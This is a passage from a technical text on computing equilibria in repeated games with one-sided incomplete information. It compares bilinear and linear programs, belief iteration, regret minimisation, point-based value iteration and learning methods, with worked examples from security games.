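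| | Attacker, permit | Attacker, restrict | Legitimate, permit | Legitimate, restrict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | 1, −1 | −1, 1 | 1, 1 | −1, −1 |
| No request | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Suppose the user is an attacker with probability 1/4. In one equilibrium, both types request access and the defender permits it, so each type gets 1 and the defender gets 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2. In another, neither type requests access because the defender would restrict it, and everyone gets 0.

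Unlike the equilibria of a zero-sum game, these two have different payoffs, and we can't combine one player's strategy from the first with the other player's strategy from the second. For example, if the defender permits requests, a user who makes none receives 1 less than they would by making them.

The access game also shows why no linear program can describe all the equilibria of a general stage. The optimal solutions of a linear program form a convex set, so the average of two of them is optimal too. In the average of the two equilibria above, everyone mixes evenly. The defender then expects 0 but could get 1/4 by always permitting, so the average is not an equilibrium.

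A secret can even hurt the player who has it. In a zero-sum game the informed player can always ignore the type, and its opponent's knowing that it has the information does no harm. Huang and Zhu set an exercise with two equally likely types in which both players get 18.5 if neither knows the type. If the first player learns the type and the second knows this, the first has a dominant action for each type, the second adjusts to it, and the payoffs fall to 12 and 14. (The second player is indifferent in the original equilibrium, so there is also a worse one without information, which gives the first player 10.5.)

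### Where the products appear

Let the uninformed player now receive $G^k(a,b)$, while the informed player still receives $M^k(a,b)$. The zero-sum case is $G=-M$. At the last stage, with belief $p$, the best-response constraints are

$$\sum_b M^k(a,b)\,y(b)\le w^k\ \text{ for every } a,k,\qquad \sum_{k,a}p^kx^k(a)\,G^k(a,b)\le g\ \text{ for every } b.$$

These are linear, and any pair of strategies satisfies them if $w^k$ and $g$ are large enough. In an equilibrium the bounds must also equal what the players actually get:

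$$\sum_{a,b}x^k(a)\,y(b)\,M^k(a,b)=w^k,\qquad \sum_{k,a,b}p^kx^k(a)\,y(b)\,G^k(a,b)=g.$$

Both equations multiply one player's unknown strategy by the other's. Joint weights absorb the product $p^kx^k(a)$, but they leave the product with $y(b)$.

In the zero-sum case we did not have to impose these equations. Minimising $\sum_kp^kw^k+g$ was enough, because the players' actual payoffs cancel and strong duality makes the minimum zero. When the payoffs are not opposed, they do not cancel, and their sum depends on both strategies together.

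Earlier stages add another product. Type $k$'s payoff from action $a$ includes a continuation value at the belief $\pi(p,x,a)$, which depends on $x$. If the uninformed player's action moves the public state, $y$ also multiplies this value. The informed player's linear program avoided this difficulty by using the average of the types' continuation values, which is concave in the belief. Here we need each type's own value and the uninformed player's value, which need not be concave or even continuous.

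### Huang and Zhu's program

Huang and Zhu (2019), in *A Dynamic Games Approach to Proactive Defense Strategies against Advanced Persistent Threats*, handle the two difficulties separately. They study an intruder who enters a company's network through a phishing email, gains higher access rights and then falsifies sensor readings in a chemical plant. Like the intruder, the defender has a private type, which is either sophisticated or primitive.

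Their method first fixes a belief for every public state at every stage. The continuation values are then known numbers, which we can add to the payoffs. Write $\bar M^k$ and $\bar G^k$ for the resulting totals, leaving out the public state. With one informed player, the program for a stage is

$$\begin{aligned}\max_{x,y,s}\quad&\sum_k\alpha^k\Big[s^k+\sum_{a,b}x^k(a)\,y(b)\,\bar M^k(a,b)\Big]+\alpha^0\Big[s^0+\sum_{k,a,b}p^kx^k(a)\,y(b)\,\bar G^k(a,b)\Big]\\ \text{subject to}\quad&\sum_b\bar M^k(a,b)\,y(b)\le -s^k\ \text{ for every } a,k,\qquad \sum_{k,a}p^kx^k(a)\,\bar G^k(a,b)\le -s^0\ \text{ for every } b,\end{aligned}$$

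where $x$ and $y$ are probability distributions and the weights $\alpha$ are any positive numbers. The scalar variables $s^k$ and $s^0$ are the negatives of the bounds $w^k$ and $g$.

Each bracket is a player's payoff minus an upper bound on what that player could get, so it cannot be positive. It is zero only if the player uses only best replies and the bound is tight. The objective is therefore zero exactly when the strategies form an equilibrium of the stage, and then $-s^k$ and $-s^0$ are the continuation values for the preceding stage. A finite stage always has an equilibrium in mixed strategies, so the maximum is always zero. If a solver stops with the objective at $-\varepsilon$, type $k$ can gain at most $\varepsilon/\alpha^k$ by deviating.

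The constraints are linear, and the objective multiplies $x$ by $y$, which makes the program bilinear. With the weights $\alpha^k=p^k$ and $\alpha^0=1$, the products combine into

$$\sum_{k,a,b}p^kx^k(a)\,y(b)\big[\bar M^k(a,b)+\bar G^k(a,b)\big].$$

When the payoffs are opposed and each type is weighted by its probability, the products in the objective cancel, and the program splits into the two linear programs for a stage with a fixed belief. With other weights, the products remain even in a zero-sum game. Weighting by probability gives a type of probability zero no weight in the objective, so we have to compute a best reply for it separately.

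If we fix $y$, the program is linear in the remaining unknowns, so we can solve for $x$, then fix the new $x$ and solve for $y$, and repeat. The objective never gets worse, but it can stop improving below zero. This happens in a one-stage prisoner's dilemma with a single type, where both players get 5 if they cooperate and 3 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 6 and the other player gets 0. Suppose the column player starts by cooperating and all weights are 1. If the row player also cooperates, each could gain 1 by defecting, so the objective is −2. If the row player defects, the column player could gain 3 by defecting, so the objective is −3. Solving for the row player's strategy therefore gives cooperation, as does solving for the column player's, and the procedure stays at −2 even though the only equilibrium is mutual defection.

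In their 2018 chapter, Huang and Zhu suggest a general nonlinear solver for small examples. Such solvers usually look for a local optimum, so it is essential to check that the objective has reached zero.

### Alternating between strategies and beliefs

The program needs beliefs, and the beliefs depend on the strategies that it computes. Huang and Zhu therefore alternate between the two:

1. Choose a starting belief for every public state at every stage.
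2. Work back from the last stage, solving the bilinear program at each state with these beliefs.
3. Work forward from the first stage, updating the beliefs by Bayes' rule from the new strategies.
4. Stop if the strategies are optimal, within a chosen tolerance, under the updated beliefs. Otherwise return to the second step, up to a set number of rounds.

They do not prove that the rounds converge. We can follow the algorithm exactly in the two-stage version of the two-type example, where guessing and correcting beliefs already failed. The types are equally likely, and the public state records the first action.

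| Round | Assumed belief in A after U and D | Probability of L after U and D | A opens with | B opens with | Updated belief in A after U and D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 | U | D | 1 and 0 |
| 2 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | D | U | 0 and 1 |
| 3 | 0 and 1 | 1 and 0 | U | D | 1 and 0 |

Round 4 repeats round 2, so the algorithm cycles forever. It enters the same cycle from any starting beliefs, as long as neither is exactly 1/2. Moving the beliefs only part of the way in each round, by smaller and smaller steps, brings them closer to 1/2, but the computed openings still jump from one extreme to the other.

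Stopping after a fixed number of rounds gives poor strategies. With the strategy from round 2, the uninformed player mistakes each type for the other and loses 1 in total. With the strategy from round 3, it loses 1/2 at the first stage and 1 at the last, which is twice the value of the game.

The equilibrium is a fixed point of the algorithm only if the solver happens to break two ties the right way. Given the belief 1/2 after both actions, every mixture is optimal for the uninformed player at the last stage, and the solver has to return mixtures in which the probability of L after D exceeds that after U by exactly 1/2. The first stage then has many equilibria, in which type A plays U with the same probability as type B plays D, and this probability can take any value. The solver has to return 1/2, since any other value would change the beliefs. The bilinear program doesn't favour either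 choice, because both ties are within a single stage.

The 2018 chapter by Huang and Zhu states that if the iteration does not converge, no perfect Bayesian equilibrium exists. The two-type example contradicts this because it has such an equilibrium even though the iteration does not converge. The 2019 paper makes no such claim and accepts approximate equilibria where an exact one may not exist.

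### More than one value at the same belief

We could instead solve the last stage at every belief, store what each player gets, and use the stored values one stage earlier. This can go wrong when the payoffs are not opposed, as in Exposing, a two-round game from *Temporal Induced Self-Play for Stochastic Bayesian Games* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2021).

In the first round, the informed player gets 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 2, whatever its type. In the second round, the uninformed player may guess that type. It gets 10 for a correct guess, −20 for a wrong one, and 0 for not guessing. The informed player gets 5 if the uninformed player guesses, right or wrong, so it wants to reveal enough about its type to make guessing worthwhile.

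If a player believes the other is type 1 with probability $p$, guessing type 1 has an expected payoff of $10p-20(1-p)=30p-20$, which is positive when $p$ is above 2/3. Chen and colleagues print a threshold of 1/3, but the rewards in their main text and the payoff tables in their appendix both give 2/3. Under the printed threshold, a player who gives each type probability 1/2 would have to guess both types at once.

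When the types are equally likely, there is an equilibrium in which both play action 1. The uninformed player's belief stays at 1/2, the uninformed player never guesses, and each type gets 1. In another equilibrium, type 1 plays action 1 and type 2 plays each action with probability 1/2. The belief in type 1 is then 2/3 after action 1 and 0 after action 2. The uninformed player guesses type 1 with probability 4/5 after action 1, and always guesses type 2 after action 2. Action 1 is worth $1+\tfrac45\cdot5=5$ and action 2 is also worth 5, so neither type gains by deviating.

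At belief 2/3 the uninformed player is indifferent between guessing and not guessing because its payoff is 0 either way, but the informed player's payoff can be anything from 0 to 5. The second equilibrium requires this payoff to be exactly 4. If the backward pass has stored only a pure-choice payoff, 0 or 5, at the beliefs 1/3 and 2/3, it finds only the first equilibrium.

There are many more equilibria in between. Suppose type 1 plays action 1 with probability 2/3 and type 2 plays it with probability 1/3. The uninformed player then believes it faces type 1 with probability 2/3 after action 1 and 1/3 after action 2, and is indifferent in both cases. If its probability of guessing is higher by 1/5 after action 2 than after action 1, both types are also indifferent between the two actions. Each type's payoff can be anything from 1 to 5, depending on these guessing probabilities.

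A complete backward pass would therefore have to store a set of payoff vectors for each belief, where each vector has one entry per type and one for the uninformed player. In a zero-sum game each type's payoff can also vary at a given belief, but all the possibilities can be described by finitely many lists of payoff bounds and their averages. The access game shows that averages cannot be relied on when the players' payoffs are not opposed.

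Chen and colleagues list a different solution as the best equilibrium for the informed player, but it is not an equilibrium. In their solution, type 1 always plays action 1 and gets 6, while type 2 plays action 1 with probability 1/3 and gets 5.333. The types get these rewards only if the uninformed player guesses after both actions, and type 2 could then get 6 by always playing action 1. No equilibrium can give either type more than 5. Both types rank the actions in the same way, so if either uses action 2, neither can get more than 5, the most that action 2 can give. If neither uses it, the belief stays at 1/2 and the uninformed player does not guess.

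Their method uses reinforcement learning to train strategies at selected beliefs, working backward from the last round, and interpolates between them. In Exposing, one version learned to play action 1 with probability 0.985 as type 1 and 0.258 as type 2, which the paper describes as very close to the optimum. But after action 1, the opponent's belief that the player is type 1 is about 0.79, the opponent guesses, and type 2 could gain about 0.74 by always playing action 1. Two other versions learned strategies close to the equilibrium in which nobody guesses. The paper's error bound covers only zero-sum games, and even in those, strategies that depend only on the belief can get close to an equilibrium of the two-type example but never reach one exactly.

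### A program for repeated security games

*Deception in Finitely Repeated Security Games* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) studies a game in which an attacker of unknown type chooses one of several targets at each stage and a defender protects a limited number of them. Both players' payoffs depend on which target the attacker chose and whether it was protected, and the attacker's payoff also depends on its type. An attacker may choose a less attractive target at first to pass for a different type.

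They prove that some equilibrium uses only the attacker's past actions, so the history can leave out the defender's. The defender also needs only a probability of protection for each target, instead of one for every possible allocation of guards. With twelve targets and three guards, this takes 12 numbers per history instead of 220.

Nguyen and colleagues avoid guessing beliefs by treating all stages at once. Given the defender's strategy, each type's best reply solves a linear program at every history, working back from the last stage, and the same is true for the defender given the attacker's strategy. A pair of strategies is an equilibrium if both sets of programs and their duals are at their optima together. In the notation used here, the condition for type $k$ after history $h$ is

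$$x_h^k(a)\Big[w_h^k-\sum_bM^k(a,b)\,y_h(b)-w^k_{(h,a)}\Big]=0\quad\text{for every } a.$$

The bracket is the amount by which action $a$ falls short of the best reply, so the type can use only actions for which the bracket is zero. The defender has similar products. Nguyen and colleagues require each product to be at most $\delta$, instead of exactly zero, and minimise $\delta$. The minimum is zero, and it is reached at the equilibria and nowhere else. With a small positive $\delta$, a type might gain more than $\delta$ by deviating, up to $NT\delta$ in a game with $N$ targets and $T$ stages.

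This program has the same obstacle as Huang and Zhu's, in a worse form. The defender's constraints contain the probability of each type and its past attacks, written as a product of one unknown per stage. By the third stage, the constraints contain products of four unknowns. Joint weights would reduce every product to two factors, but not to one.

The equilibrium condition in the paper applies only to histories that occur in play. To extend the solution to other histories, Nguyen and colleagues choose a belief by letting each player make rare mistakes, solve the remaining game at that belief and insert the result into the original solution. Their proof allows any equilibrium of the remaining game. In the earlier example where U triples the later payoffs, however, choosing the wrong equilibrium after the unused action gives type B a reason to deviate. The combined solution must therefore be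 checked again for profitable deviations at the start of the game.

In the experiments, which used randomly drawn payoffs, attackers deceived more often when there were more targets and less often when the defender could protect nearly all of them. A defender who learned from past attacks without allowing for deception lost heavily to a deceptive attacker. Allowing for deception removed most of that loss.

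### Perfect Bayesian equilibria in general game trees

*Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman, 2026) gives an algorithm for any finite two-player game tree. The algorithm does not require public states or a particular pattern of private information. It adapts counterfactual regret minimisation, a standard method for poker, and uses no linear programming.

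The algorithm starts with uniform mixed strategies and uniform beliefs at every information set (a group of positions that the player to move cannot tell apart). In each round, it computes the payoff each action would have earned at each information set under the current beliefs and strategies. It subtracts the current mixed strategy's payoff from this and adds the result to a running total, called the action's regret. The next mixed strategy gives each action a probability proportional to its positive regret.

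The algorithm then uses Bayes' rule to compute the beliefs wherever play can arrive. Elsewhere, it ranks the positions by how plausible they are under the strategies and divides the belief evenly among the most plausible. After the last round, it averages the mixtures from all rounds and recomputes the beliefs from the averages.

The algorithm again alternates between strategies and beliefs, but it also averages the mixtures across rounds. This matters in the two-stage example at even odds, where the mixtures keep changing but their averages approach the equilibrium found earlier. The algorithm can find this equilibrium because it stores a separate mixture for each history, even when different histories lead to the same beliefs.

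Konicki and colleagues prove convergence only for zero-sum games. For other games, they report experiments on about 2,000 game trees derived from variants of the card game Goofspiel, with payoffs of around 10. After 500 rounds, the most a player could gain by changing one action at any information set averaged about 0.01. After 5,000 rounds, it averaged 0.0073 for the smaller variant and 0.0096 for the larger. These are good approximations, but the error fell so slowly that it is unclear whether it would ever reach zero. In general, low regret makes the joint record of play a kind of correlated equilibrium, in which the players' actions may depend on each other. Averaging each player's strategy separately discards that dependence, so outside zero-sum games the result need not be an equilibrium.

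### What makes the problem linear again

One way to remove the products is to guess the support of each player's strategy, which is the set of actions played with positive probability. Once the supports are fixed, the equilibrium conditions at the last stage are linear. Each type's used actions must earn exactly $w^k$ and its other actions at most $w^k$, while the uninformed player's used actions must earn exactly $g$ and the others at most $g$. The conditions for the types contain only $y$ and $w$, and those for the uninformed player contain only the joint weights and $g$. A linear program can find a solution or show that there is none.

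With $K$ types, $I$ actions for the informed player and $J$ for the uninformed player, there are $(2^I-1)^K(2^J-1)$ possible guesses. For ten types and five actions on each side, that is about $2.5\times10^{16}$. We can also guess the supports at all histories together, so that we don't have to guess beliefs. The two-stage example has nine mixtures with three possible supports each, or 19,683 guesses. We get the equilibrium found earlier by guessing that everyone mixes at the first stage and that, at the last stage, the uninformed player mixes, type A plays U and type B plays D. Lemke's algorithm, a relative of the simplex method, usually finds an equilibrium without trying all the guesses, but in the worst case it takes exponentially many steps.

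The problem also becomes linear if one player can commit to a strategy in public before the other chooses. Suppose the uninformed player does so in a one-stage game and wants each type $k$ to reply with a particular action $a_k$. Its best commitment solves

$$\max_y\sum_{k,b}p^kG^k(a_k,b)\,y(b)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_bM^k(a_k,b)\,y(b)\ge\sum_bM^k(a,b)\,y(b)\ \text{ for every } a,k,$$

with $y$ a probability distribution. We solve this program for every assignment of actions to types and keep the best result. Ten types with five actions each give about 9.8 million programs. In a longer game the uninformed player can commit to its whole strategy in the same way, with a sequence of actions for each type in place of $a_k$. It needs no beliefs during play, because it will not reconsider.

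The uninformed player can do better in Exposing if it can commit to a strategy. It can promise to guess type 1 with probability 4/5 after action 1 and always to guess type 2 after action 2. Both actions are then worth 5 to both types. If type 1 chooses action 1 and type 2 chooses action 2, the uninformed player gets $\tfrac12\cdot8+\tfrac12\cdot10=9$, compared with at most 2.5 in any equilibrium. Without the commitment it would break the promise, because after action 1 it would be certain of the type and would always guess. The result also requires both types to break ties this way. The uninformed player can't ensure that by changing its strategy slightly, as a leader often can, because any change that makes one type strictly prefer its action makes the other type prefer that action too.

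Nguyen and colleagues consider a defender who commits to only one stage at a time. Because the defender can choose from infinitely many mixtures, they leave open whether an equilibrium exists and suggest a finite grid of mixtures instead. For two targets, two types and one guard, they prove that if the defender chooses its commitments without randomising, there is an equilibrium in which the attacker never deceives.

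Correlated play removes the products with a single linear program. A mediator asks the informed player for its type and then privately recommends an action to each player. Let $\mu^k(a,b)$ be the probability of recommending $a$ and $b$ after the report $k$. This joint probability takes the place of the product $x^k(a)y(b)$. The uninformed player follows its recommendations if

$$\sum_{k,a}p^k\mu^k(a,b)\big[G^k(a,b)-G^k(a,b')\big]\ge0\quad\text{for every } b,b'.$$

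The informed player must gain nothing by reporting a false type $j$, by disobeying, or by doing both:

$$\sum_a r^{kj}(a)\le\sum_{a,b}\mu^k(a,b)\,M^k(a,b),\qquad r^{kj}(a)\ge\sum_b\mu^j(a,b)\,M^k(a',b)\quad\text{for every } k,j,a,a'.$$

Here the extra variable $r^{kj}(a)$ bounds what type $k$ can earn from the recommendation $a$ after reporting $j$. All these constraints are linear, and we can maximise any weighted sum of the players' payoffs. Every ordinary equilibrium of the stage satisfies them, but the players may need a mediator to achieve the solution. In a game with several stages, the recommendations can depend on all earlier ones, so the program grows with the history.

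In Exposing, the mediator can tell both types to play action 1 and then pass the reported type on to the uninformed player. Lying gains nothing, since the informed player gets 5 for any guess. The outcomes compare as follows:

| Arrangement | Type 1 | Type 2 | Uninformed player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium without guessing | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Equilibrium in which type 2 mixes evenly | 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
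| Commitment by the uninformed player | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| Mediator | 6 | 6 | 10 |

In a zero-sum game, neither commitment nor a mediator would change the value. The uninformed player can ignore the mediator's recommendations and play a security strategy, and the informed player can do the same after reporting a type at random.

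## Keeping the computation manageable

For zero-sum games the linear programs are exact, but the number of histories grows so quickly that adding a few stages can make a computer run out of memory. We can shrink the programs by storing less, accept an approximate answer, or use results about long games that don't require working through each stage.

### Counting variables and constraints

A game with two types, two actions per player, one public state and ten stages has too many complete plans to list in a payoff table. Even if the uninformed player reacts only to the informed player's past actions, it must choose an action after each of 1,023 histories, which gives $2^{1023}$ plans, or about $10^{308}$.

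A program over the full game tree needs only one joint weight for each combination of public history, type and action. A ten-stage game has 349,525 public histories, each with four weights, one guaranteed amount, two inequalities and two equalities. Leaving out the uninformed player's past actions reduces the number of histories to 1,023. The stage-by-stage method solves even smaller programs, but many more of them.

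| Program | Variables | Constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Full game tree | 1,747,625 | 1,398,100 |
| Informed player, own past actions only | 5,115 | 4,092 |
| Uninformed player, all stages at once | 2,048 | 3,071 |
| First stage only, with stored pieces | 7 | at most 900 |

(The table does not count the requirement that weights and probabilities be non-negative.)

The difference between the methods increases with the number of public states. If any action can lead to any of five states, the number of histories in the informed player's program grows tenfold per stage and reaches a billion at stage ten. The stage program needs only one continuation variable for each action and next state, plus a separate set of pieces for each state.

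### How the pieces multiply

The 900 constraints in the last row come mostly from the linear pieces of the nine-stage value, since each piece limits both continuation variables. In the two-type example, the values for one to five stages have 2, 4, 7, 14 and 28 pieces. Every list of payoff bounds for $n$ stages shares its bound for type A or for type B with some list for $n-1$ stages, so the number of lists can at most double with each added stage. The nine-stage value therefore has at most 448 pieces. The search described earlier solves about two programs per piece, or up to about 1,800 small programs for all nine values.

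The number of candidate pieces grows much faster in other problems. In *Solving Zero-Sum One-Sided Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, Horák, Bošanský and colleagues (2020) describe the exact method for a single decision-maker who cannot see the state. It combines each action with every way of assigning an old piece to each possible observation. With two actions and two observations, two pieces produce 8 candidates at the first stage, then 128, 32,768 and more than two billion at the next three if none are removed. Most candidates are usually redundant, so it is worth removing them at every stage.

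For the game, a list $w_i$ is worth keeping only if it gives the lowest value at some belief. To find out, we solve

$$\max_{p,d}\; d\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_kp^k\big(w_j^k-w_i^k\big)\ge d\ \text{ for every } j\ne i,$$

with $p$ a probability distribution. If the optimal $d$ is zero or less, we can delete $w_i$ without changing the value. For example, $(\tfrac34,\tfrac34)$ is redundant once we have $(1,\tfrac12)$ and $(\tfrac12,1)$, because it is their average. A cheaper test deletes a list if some other list is at least as low for every type, but it misses cases like this one.

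We can also delete lists whose removal raises the value only slightly. If the deletions at each stage raise the value by at most $\delta$, the error after $N$ stages is at most $N\delta$. The error can only make the computed value too high, and the uninformed player can still enforce that value with the remaining lists.

### Bounds from a few beliefs

Concavity gives bounds on both sides after we have solved the game at only a few beliefs. Suppose we know the values $v_i$ at the beliefs $p_i$, together with a list of payoff bounds for each. The value lies on or below every plane given by a list, and on or above any average of the known values. The lower bound at a belief $p$ is therefore

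$$\max_{\lambda\ge0}\;\sum_i\lambda_iv_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_i\lambda_ip_i=p.$$

To use it one stage earlier, we replace the limits on the continuation variables with

$$c(a,s')=\sum_i\lambda_i(a,s')\,v_i(s'),\qquad\sum_i\lambda_i(a,s')\,p_i^k=Z(a,k)\ \text{ for every } k.$$

These constraints are linear too. The informed player can guarantee the lower bound by using a private lottery to move the belief to the stored points, and the uninformed player can enforce the upper bound with a strategy based on the stored lists.

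The two-type example with three stages and even odds shows how this works. Suppose we have solved the two-stage game only at beliefs 0, 1/2 and 1, where its values are 0, 3/4 and 0, and that the solver returned the lists $(2,0)$, $(\tfrac34,\tfrac34)$ and $(0,2)$. The three-stage value then has a lower bound of 1 and an upper bound of 17/16. In the upper-bound calculation, the informed player plays the rewarding action with probability 5/8, which leads to beliefs of 3/8 and 5/8. At these beliefs, the bounds on the two-stage value are 3/16 apart. Solving the two-stage game there adds the lists $(1,\tfrac12)$ and $(\tfrac12,1)$, which lower the upper bound on the three-stage value to 1. Since the lower bound is also 1, the value is exactly 1.

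A regular grid of beliefs is practical only for a few types. A grid whose probabilities are multiples of $1/C$ has $\binom{C+K-1}{K-1}$ points for $K$ types. Steps of 0.01 give 101 points for two types but about four trillion for ten. Rounding each belief to the nearest grid point also loses the bounds on the value. Horák and colleagues describe a method for a single decision-maker that rounds beliefs this way, and note that its values can oscillate and may be neither upper nor lower bounds on the true value.

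### Point-based methods

Point-based methods choose the beliefs as they go, as in the three-stage calculation above. Horák, Bošanský and Pěchouček (2017), in *Heuristic Search Value Iteration for One-Sided Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, developed one for discounted games in which one player sees everything except the opponent's current action. Their uninformed player maximises, so their upper and lower bounds trade places here. The method works as follows:

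1. Start with an upper bound from the uninformed player's even mixture, and a lower bound from the easier game in which the uninformed player sees the state.
2. At the current belief, solve the stage program with the upper bound. Its solution is an optimistic strategy for the informed player, and this determines the next beliefs.
3. Move to the next belief where the bounds differ by the most beyond the allowed error, weighted by the probability of reaching it.
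4. When every next belief is accurate enough, go back along the path and solve again at each belief, adding a new list and a new point.
5. Repeat from the prior until the bounds there are close enough.

The allowed error grows with depth because discounting makes later mistakes matter less. It also includes a margin, so completing a belief also makes a small neighbourhood around it accurate. Only finitely many such neighbourhoods fit into the set of beliefs, so the method always finishes, but their number can grow exponentially with the number of hidden states.

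Horák and colleagues tested the method on pursuit, search and patrolling games with payoffs scaled to a range of 100, stopping when the bounds were within 1 of each other. The number of states was a poor guide to the running time. A search game with 4,656 states took 27 minutes, while one with 964 states took 3.5 hours because its defenders had a harder coordination problem. A pursuit game took 9 seconds on a three-by-three grid and 3.5 hours on a three-by-six grid.

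The 2020 paper by Horák and colleagues adds a way for the uninformed player to play from the stored bounds. At each stage, the player keeps a current list and solves for a mixed action and new lists that together enforce the current one. This is the same idea as carrying payoff bounds from stage to stage, and its guarantee likewise holds when the player's belief is wrong.

Sometimes we can describe the belief itself with fewer numbers. *Compact Representation of Value Function in Partially Observable Stochastic Games* considers a defender who does not know which computers in a network an attacker controls. A network of 20 computers has 262,145 possible states, so the paper replaces the full belief with 20 numbers, one for each computer's probability of being infected. The calculation then lets the attacker choose any full belief that fits these numbers. This can only favour the attacker,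 so the result is still a valid bound for the defender. In the experiments, the bound was within 1% of the original method's answer and took far less time to compute.

Researchers have since extended these methods to games in which both players lack information. Horák and Bosanský, in *Solving Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Public Observations*, approximate the value of games with hundreds of states in which each player can reconstruct the other's belief. Delage, Dibangoye and colleagues (2022), in *HSVI can solve zero-sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, drop that requirement and prove that their search reaches any chosen accuracy in finite time. *An ε-Optimal Sequential Approach for Solving zs-POSGs* (2026) handles the two players' decisions one at a time in the calculation. This doubles the number of steps, but each update is a single linear program. The updates run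 backward from the last stage over a sample of the situations that play can reach.

### Learning strategies at sampled beliefs

Chen and colleagues, whose reinforcement-learning method was discussed earlier with the game Exposing, train separate neural networks for each stage and sampled belief. For beliefs between the sampled ones, they average the learned strategies and values, giving more weight to nearby samples. They found that a single network for all beliefs often failed, because a small change in the belief can require a completely different strategy.

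For zero-sum games with $N$ rounds, they bound the gain from deviating by

$$\varepsilon=N\Big(d\,N\,D+\frac{c}{\sqrt T}\Big).$$

Here $D$ is the range of payoffs in one round, $d$ is the largest distance from any belief to the nearest sampled one, $T$ is the number of training iterations, and $c$ depends on the learning algorithm. The first term grows with the square of the number of rounds. With ten rounds, payoffs between 0 and 1, and $d=0.01$, this term equals 1, which is a tenth of the largest possible total payoff.

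Chen and colleagues compared their method with the nonlinear program of Nguyen and colleagues on repeated security games with two attacker types. The table shows the most a player could gain by deviating in the two-target games, averaged over 21 priors. The two learning methods use policy gradients, which adjust the network directly towards higher payoffs, and regret matching, which favours actions that would have done better in the past.

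| Rounds | Nonlinear program | Policy gradient | Regret matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about $10^{-8}$ | 0.053 | 0.008 |
| 4 | about $10^{-6}$ | 0.112 | 0.065 |
| 6 | about $10^{-5}$ | 0.211 | 0.190 |
| 8 | out of memory | 0.329 | 0.331 |
| 10 | out of memory | 0.473 | 0.499 |

The policy-gradient error grew about ninefold as the number of rounds increased from two to ten. With five targets, the error rose from 0.120 to 0.842, and the nonlinear program again ran out of memory at eight rounds. Chen and colleagues estimated the remaining errors at about 0.1% of the total payoff.

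Learning is most useful in this comparison because the players' payoffs are not opposed. In the zero-sum version with two targets and ten rounds, the informed player's linear program has only the 5,115 variables counted above, which is small for a modern solver. Chen and colleagues' policy-gradient method had an average error of 0.446 on that version. With five targets, the same linear program would have about 27 million variables, which makes storing pieces or learning more attractive.

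According to the theorem, the learned strategies also become a perfect Bayesian equilibrium as $d$ goes to zero and $T$ to infinity. This cannot be true of the limiting strategies in every game, because they depend only on the belief, and the two-stage version of the two-type example has no perfect Bayesian equilibrium in such strategies at even odds. Suppose that in this example the sampled beliefs nearest to 1/2 are 0.49, where the uninformed player plays L, and 0.51, where it plays R, and that we interpolate linearly between them. This gives an approximate equilibrium like the one described earlier. The types move the belief to 0.505 after U and 0.495 after D, interpolation gives the required responses, and the uninformed player could gain only 0.0025 by deviating.

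A finer sample makes this gain smaller but never removes it. The limit claim therefore makes sense only if it is about approximate equilibria. It then means that enough sampling and training can bring the possible gain below any given positive number.

### A game that needs no large program

Some games have enough structure that we can write down an equilibrium directly. *Deceptive Path Planning* (Rostobaya, Berneburg and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who travels through a network to one of two goals. The defender, who does not know which goal is the real one, assigns new resources to one goal after each move, in proportion to the length of the move, and cannot take them back. The attacker wants as few resources as possible at the real goal. On a grid with four directions, 15 moves allow up to a billion routes.

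The defender only needs to remember the attacker's minimum distance so far from the more likely goal. If a move of length $\ell$ reduces this minimum distance from $c$ to $c'$, the defender chooses that goal with probability $(c-c')/\ell$, so the expected resources assigned there are $c-c'$. Over a whole journey to that goal, these amounts add up to the initial distance, whatever route the attacker takes. The minimum distance therefore works like a payoff bound, since it is the amount the attacker type with that goal still has to concede.

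The attacker's strategy uses at most three paths. If its goal is the less likely one, it takes the best path against the defender's rule. If its goal is the more likely one, it randomises between two paths that follow the first for different distances before turning off. With priors of 0.6 and 0.4, an attacker with the more likely goal takes the later turn-off with probability 2/3. Since $\tfrac23\times0.6=0.4$, the defender then finds both goals equally likely between the two turn-offs and is willing to randomise.

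Rostobaya and colleagues prove that these strategies form an equilibrium for any such network in which both goals can be reached from everywhere. Their proof requires that the defender's choices not affect the attacker's position and that every unit of resources go to one goal or the other. The defender can then favour the more likely goal at each step without considering how its choice affects later play. Rostobaya and colleagues are still working on extensions to random movement and more than two goals.

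### Discounted games without a last stage

If later payments count for less, we can stop the calculation after enough stages. Let payments lie between 0 and 1, and let each stage have $\gamma$ times the weight of the one before. The stages after stage $N$ then add at most $\gamma^N/(1-\gamma)$ to the total. With $\gamma=0.95$, the largest possible total is 20, and stopping after 90 stages keeps the error below 0.2, or 1% of that total. A program with one table of weights per history would need about $10^{27}$ tables, so for horizons this long we have to store pieces or points.

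We can use fewer stages by starting from a good guess for the remaining value instead of zero. Horák and colleagues prove that each backward step multiplies the largest error in the guess by at most $\gamma$, so repeating the step converges to the value of the infinite game from any starting guess.

A few infinite games have exact solutions. In *Notes on a stochastic game with information structure*, Ferguson, Shapley and Weber (2002) solve one with two hidden states. In the first state, the uninformed player loses 1 if it chooses the second column. In the second, it loses a fixed amount if it chooses the first column and the informed player chooses the top row. The game moves from the first state to the second at random, without the uninformed player noticing. The informed player can return the game to the first state by choosing the bottom row, which the uninformed player sees.

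The uninformed player needs to remember only how many stages have passed since the last return. If the fixed amount is 1 and the first state lasts with probability 1/2, the uninformed player chooses the first column right after a return. From then on, it chooses that column with a constant probability, which approaches 1/4 as $\gamma$ approaches 1. The long-run value is also 1/4 per stage. The informed player's optimal strategy is the same for every discount factor.

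### Aumann and Maschler's theorem

Without discounting, the total payoff grows forever, so we use the average per stage. Let $f(p)$ be the value of the average table at belief $p$, which is what the informed player can earn per stage if it ignores its type. For a fixed type and a single public state, Aumann and Maschler showed that the long-run average value is $\operatorname{cav}f(p)$, where $\operatorname{cav}f$ is the smallest concave function that is nowhere below $f$.

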